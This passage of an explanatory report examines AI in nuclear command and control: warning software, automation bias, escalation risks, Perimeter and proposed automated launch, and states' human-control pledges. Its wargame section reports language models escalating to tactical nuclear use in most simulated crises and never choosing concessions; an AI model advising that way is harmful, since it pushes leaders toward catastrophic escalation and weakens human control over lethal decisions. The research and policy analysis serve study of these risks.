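Better software could still prevent some of these errors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It judges whether something is probably a missile from its shape and from how fast and how high it is flying, and would probably not classify sunlight on clouds as one. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual readings from a failing sensor.

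AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Lin thinks it could resolve conflicting signals faster, though he warns that it could also produce false signs of attack. In the timeline above, cutting the officers' assessment from five minutes to one would give the leader 16 minutes instead of 12. The extra time helps only if people use it to check the warning. A military that can assess a warning in one minute may also come to expect a decision sooner.

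Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon should use AI to predict how an enemy would react to American moves. In his example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. A model might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several.

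Peters rightly argues that it would be irresponsible not to use models if they can predict an adversary better than people can, but nobody knows how to establish whether they can. Checking the accuracy of a 2 per cent forecast would require many comparable wars. Lin considers AI less risky when people have time to review its output and can compare it with a known right answer. These criteria favour the warning software over Peters's proposal. Engineers can later find out whether an object was a missile, but they cannot find out what China would have done after an attack that never happened.

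### Automation bias and inadvertent escalation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader still makes the decision, but has no other information. Shanahan, a retired American general, expects stress and time pressure to make the bias worse. He also worries about AI outside the nuclear system, such as a language model that helps write an intelligence assessment, because leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading.

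Greater accuracy could make this problem worse. Petrov doubted the satellites partly because they were new and people had already questioned their reliability. An officer whose system had been right for 20 years would have much less reason to doubt a false alarm.

James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) is about a wider danger, inadvertent escalation, in which actions make a conflict more dangerous without being meant to. It opens with an imagined "flash war" between China and the United States that lasts less than two hours and kills millions of people. Afterwards, neither side can explain what happened. Arms Control Today's review, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), quotes Johnson's view that faster systems and shorter decision times will probably "reduce the scope for de-escalating situations".

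The political scientist Barry Posen identified three causes of inadvertent escalation: defensive preparations that look offensive, the confusion of war, and military plans that favour attack. Building on his work, Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, adds that AI creates new steps on the "escalation ladder", the strategist Herman Kahn's image of a conflict rising from minor clashes to all-out nuclear war. A country may escalate a conflict without meaning to by launching a new kind of attack that it considers minor but its enemy considers grave.

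Lin gives the example of a country that lets an AI system launch non-nuclear attacks on the satellites its enemy uses to aim conventional weapons. If the enemy's nuclear forces also depend on those satellites, the enemy may think a nuclear attack is coming, even though the AI has no connection to any nuclear weapon.

Johnson's scenario is hypothetical, so it cannot show how likely a real war is. Fast conventional fighting forces a leader to make a fast nuclear decision only if the leader also fears losing the nuclear forces or the means to command them. Johnson's argument is therefore most convincing where conventional and nuclear forces share satellites or communications, as in Lin's example.

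### Disinformation and cyberattacks

In 2016, a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* cites the incident as a modern example of the old fear that a third party could provoke a war between two nuclear-armed states.

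The hoax worked without AI because a minister did not check a made-up article. AI makes such forgeries cheaper to produce and more convincing. Shanahan mentions deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) of leaders making statements in a crisis, and disinformation written to distort the signs that intelligence officers watch for. A government can usually expose a fake within hours or days. That was soon enough in 2016, when neither country was preparing to fire, but it might be too late during a missile alert.

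Cyberattacks could make it harder for leaders to tell why a system has failed. If a leader loses contact with a missile base, the cause could be a technical fault, a hacker or the first stage of an attack. Johnson describes a scenario in which a third party breaks into a state's nuclear command system while posing as someone else, and the victim mistakes the intrusion for preparation for a first strike. A direct line between the leaders of the victim and the suspected state would help, provided both trusted that the voice on it was real.

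### How language models behave in simulated crises

Researchers began testing language models in simulated conflicts before armed forces had much experience with such models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented countries and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. Both experiments used models that are now long out of date.

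In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a much more elaborate test in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

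Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it deliberately once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation turned a lesser nuclear action into an all-out attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

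Both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals, such as alerts, in 95 per cent of these games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in also 95 per cent. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to the first result. Peters cites the second when he writes that AI employed nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts. The second figure is higher than any single model's rate of use because a game counts if either player used a weapon.

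GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. With a deadline, its win rate against the other models also rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne suspects that its training discouraged escalation but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The effect of deadlines matters for real advice because leaders have limited time to respond to a missile warning.

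The games also gave the models reasons to be aggressive. In one scenario, a leader was told that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited the phrase when it decided to press its advantage. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, including one with a high tolerance for risk. Some of the aggression may therefore come from the models following the script they were given.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) gives a calmer picture. The researchers put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models from American and Chinese developers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advises a real nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options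 in random order.

The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use was lowest for Baidu's ERNIE, at 8 per cent, and highest for Zhipu's GLM, at 23 per cent. Nuclear use alone made up less than 2 per cent of every model's answers. The advice also varied by country, with models on average choosing a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

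All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness, so a stricter setting might produce more consistent answers. But consistency would not make the advice good. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

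Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts games in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, independently of the others, it would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games, still far below 64 to 86 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of the games, in which models played to win, remembered earlier provocations and faced an opponent that was also escalating. Payne also offered several limited forms of nuclear attack, while the benchmark had a single option for nuclear use. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

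Neither study shows what people would do, because Payne had no human players in the same games and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to compare with the models'. The studies also did not test whether an officer would follow a model's advice, which is where automation bias would matter. Developers have since released newer models, which could be more or less restrained.

Experiments in which officers face the same crisis with and without a model's advice would be more informative. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models work together. In the meantime, Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear options. If they had time, advisers who knew a model had helped could at least ask it the same question again.

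## Automated launch and the promise of human control

A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack can arrange its retaliation in advance. The Soviet Union did this with a system named Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand.

### How Perimeter works

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from a few former insiders. One of them, Valery Yarynich, served on the Soviet General Staff and helped build it. His account in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* largely matches the description by Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*. With details from other accounts, the steps are:

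1. Senior officials turn the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors watch for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, such as tremors, radiation, light and changes in air pressure.
3. If they register one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes the leaders are too, and passes launch authority to officers in a protected bunker.
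5. If the officers authorize it, command missiles take off. They carry radio transmitters, and they broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles as they fly.

Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that Perimeter went on duty in 1985 with three officers in the bunker. The nuclear missiles would have launched from their silos about half an hour after an attack, even if their crews were dead.

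Soviet planners reportedly also considered a fully automatic system, in which a computer would have launched the missiles without a human decision. They rejected it and kept officers in the bunker. People have confused the two systems ever since because they share a nickname. Blair (1993), a former American missile officer, described Perimeter as a way to launch thousands of warheads automatically after the leaders' deaths. That description fits the last step, in which the missiles launch without crews in the silos, better than it fits the decision to launch, which was left to the officers.

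On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair later explained that the launches were an exercise of the doomsday system. The first was presumably a command missile that sent the launch signal to the second. The United States also had command missiles, but it used them to relay an order that a person had already given.

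Yarynich saw Perimeter as a protection against hasty decisions, according to The Citizen's *Dead Hand’s nuclear revenge*. A Soviet leader who received an unclear warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. This is an advantage over launch under attack. But the safeguards are less independent than they look, because a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, could both trip the sensors and cut the link to the leaders. Three officers with very little information would then have to decide whether to start an all-out war.

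Perimeter probably still exists. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, told an interviewer in the late 2010s that it was working and that Russia had improved it. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may be active in some form. The original system ran on fixed rules, and there is no public evidence that Russia has added machine learning.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

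Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States may need an automated system of its own. Their main concern was time, because a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without any warning.

Lowther and McGiffin first consider three other responses. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but this would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans and perhaps of its leaders. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, an option they call antithetical to American values. Or it could station missiles close to Russia and China, so that all sides had equally little time to react and therefore a reason to negotiate, but this would fail if one side refused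 to talk.

Under their fourth option, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the launch. This goes much further than Perimeter, which waits for a nuclear explosion and then leaves the decision to an officer. The American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, so a false alarm like the one Petrov dismissed could start a war before anything had exploded.

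Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI is "no panacea" and that nobody can train it on repeated nuclear wars as one can on repeated games of Go. They say their primary concern is the loss of decision time, whichever remedy the government chooses. But they returned to the idea in March 2024 in a War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Very few scholars agree with them.

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the new Russian weapons barely change the problem. Over long distances, Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon drone cannot reach an air base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a serious threat, but they have been one for decades.

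O'Brien also doubts that software could make the decision well. A Go program always has complete and accurate information about the board, but in a crisis an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and then start destroying them. If the software treated every lost signal as an attack, it would be dangerous, and if it ignored lost signals, it would be no better than the people it replaced. O'Brien would rather have more mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, or sealed letters of instruction aboard submarines.

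O'Brien's argument is stronger. Even if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, American missile submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. The United States therefore needs someone alive and able to give the order, and O'Brien's cheaper measures would help ensure that.

### Automation as a means of coercion

Lowther and McGiffin want automation to deter an attack, but a state could also use it to get its way in a crisis. Threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are normally hard to believe, because carrying them out would be suicidal. Strategists compare such a confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win. Handing the launch decision to a computer would have a similar effect, because the computer would launch regardless of the consequences.

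Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and President Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

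In the first two studies, members of the public each read one version. The second study dropped the explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. In the third, 117 members of Parliament read both versions in random order.

| Sample | Thought Russian nuclear use more likely if automated | More reluctant to defy an automated threat | Thought an accident more likely if automated |
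|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No, about 39% in both versions | Yes, by about 9 points | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported military action, so automating the threat was far from guaranteed to succeed.

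*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz's summary of the research, says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That is broadly right for the public, but the MPs' answers fit the theory less well, because they became more cautious without thinking a nuclear strike any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates, or found backing down easier to justify to voters if a machine was involved. Nine points among 117 MPs is only about ten or eleven people, and because they saw both versions, some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

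The experiment also leaves out the hardest step for a real government, which is convincing its enemy that the machine is on and that nobody can override it. A leader would also have to accept the risk of an accident. Still, a reckless leader could find the results encouraging.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made statements in favour of human control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects their wording, which differs in important ways. Several of the statements were made for conferences reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes five of the nine as nuclear powers.

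| State | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Posture review, 2022; NPT report, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
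| Russia | NPT report, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field, under top leaders' oversight |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Supports human control over decisions on nuclear use and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |
| Israel and North Korea | No clear official position | Nothing |

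The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, the only one China and the United States have made together on the subject, requires only that a person make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could still assess the warning, choose the targets and transmit the order. The American, British and French wording also requires human involvement before and after the decision. All three countries and Pakistan endorsed the document from a 2024 summit on military AI that includes this broader wording. Britain separately promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times. China's 2025 arms control paper calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", but does not mention the information that leaders receive.

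The Trump administration's May 2026 report largely settles the doubt Saalman raised in February about whether the 2022 promise still stood, but its wording is slightly different. The 2022 version required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision, while the new one requires a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing it. A lawyer could argue that one person somewhere in the process is now enough, although nothing suggests the administration meant to weaken the promise.

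Russia's statement is the vaguest, because it gives people a decisive role but still leaves room for machines to do a great deal. The head of its Strategic Rocket Forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the military had not fully studied the technology. Better technology could remove this practical objection.

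US law is weaker than the government's promise of human control. Under section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, it is US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. That principle does not cover how AI may inform those decisions. A bill introduced in both houses of Congress in 2023 would have gone further on launch by banning the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but Congress did not pass it. The Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, includes no later legislation.

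### What the promises leave open

Governments have not agreed on what human control means. In the Pentagon's definition, a human in the loop must select and authorize specific targets. Another state might accept a human on the loop, who can stop an automatic action but does not have to approve it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report, found that countries also use the term NC3 differently. In China it refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American definition covers much more infrastructure.

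Saltini and Pan (2024) point out in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that there is no simple way for a rival to verify that a state is keeping its promise of human control. Inspectors would need access to the state's most secret networks to see who or what approves a launch, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. The same access would help an enemy plan an attack on those networks.

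The largest gap in the promise of human control concerns AI-generated advice. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander was referring to analyzing large amounts of data, not launching missiles. But an analyst who reads an AI summary and passes it on is also a human in the loop, and the American promise sets no standard for how much of the underlying evidence that analyst must check. Automation bias could make such a check almost worthless.

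Time pressure further weakens human control. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. A person could formally make a decision in that time, but would have to rely on what the computer reported.

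### Proposals and objections

Governments can take some useful steps alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) proposes that every nuclear-armed state conduct fail-safe reviews, independent and periodic checks for ways its weapons might be used by accident or without authority. The United States undertook one in 2022. New reviews could trace where AI affects warnings and advice, which the pledges leave vague. They would do little to reassure a rival, because the findings would be secret.

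The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes the kind of testing this would take. The Pentagon would measure how often a model invents facts when given realistic military data, stage attacks on the model, and observe how operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. The last test is the most valuable because it would measure automation bias directly.

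Saltini and Pan want governments to keep the risk of accidental launch below a numerical limit, such as 1 in 10 million per year. They borrow the method from nuclear power stations, where engineers estimate the probability of each failure that could lead to an accident. Suppose an AI warning system falsely reports an attack once every ten years. Automatic checks miss the error 1 time in 100, officers then miss it 1 time in 100, and the leader then orders a launch 1 time in 100. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million per year, which equals the limit.

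But a leader who hears that the software, the checks and the officers all agree is unlikely to be so skeptical. If the leader ordered a launch half the time, the risk would be 1 in 200,000, or 50 times the limit. The result depends mostly on human behavior that nobody has measured under a real nuclear attack. Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human and organizational failures poorly, and that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify. Governments would still learn from the exercise which safeguards matter most. It would be much less useful as a treaty limit, because each side would calculate its own score.

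International agreement is more promising on particular functions than on AI in general. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 meeting where more than 60 specialists sorted the possible uses of AI into eight groups. They thought AI might be relatively safe in research and development but could carry extreme risks in decision support. The report's options include explicit limits on AI in launch functions and safeguards against its gradual spread from maintenance or monitoring into more sensitive work.

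Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, which they think no state yet operates. The ban would probably have to cover drones that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, because states could otherwise evade it by calling those drones conventional. Poseidon would be an immediate obstacle. They also suggest rules of conduct modelled on the 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea, and hotlines for incidents involving AI. Rules and hotlines are easier to accept because a state can observe its rival's behavior without inspecting any software, but they would do little about bad advice inside a government.

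Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls for a binding commitment to human control and for talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. It also recommends that states move away from prompt retaliation. This change would give leaders more time to question a machine's advice and would not require governments to agree on a definition of AI.

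The major nuclear powers are not holding the talks needed to produce shared definitions. As a first step, Su and colleagues propose a UN study in which states would identify the risks they consider most urgent. The General Assembly has already sought views on military AI through resolution 79/239. In its reply, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. It has also argued that talk of governing military AI is premature while states lack a common understanding. The first objection has some merit, but together the two leave little room for progress, because states would have to negotiate to reach that understanding.

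Some states without nuclear weapons object for the opposite reason. In private meetings, their officials have said that a promise of human control might make it seem legitimate for a human to order a nuclear attack. Because of such objections, the United States left the principle out of the 2023 declaration on military AI that it was asking other countries to support. A narrower text could ban automated launch while stating that it does not endorse any use of nuclear weapons. That might satisfy these states, but nuclear-armed states would still have to support it.
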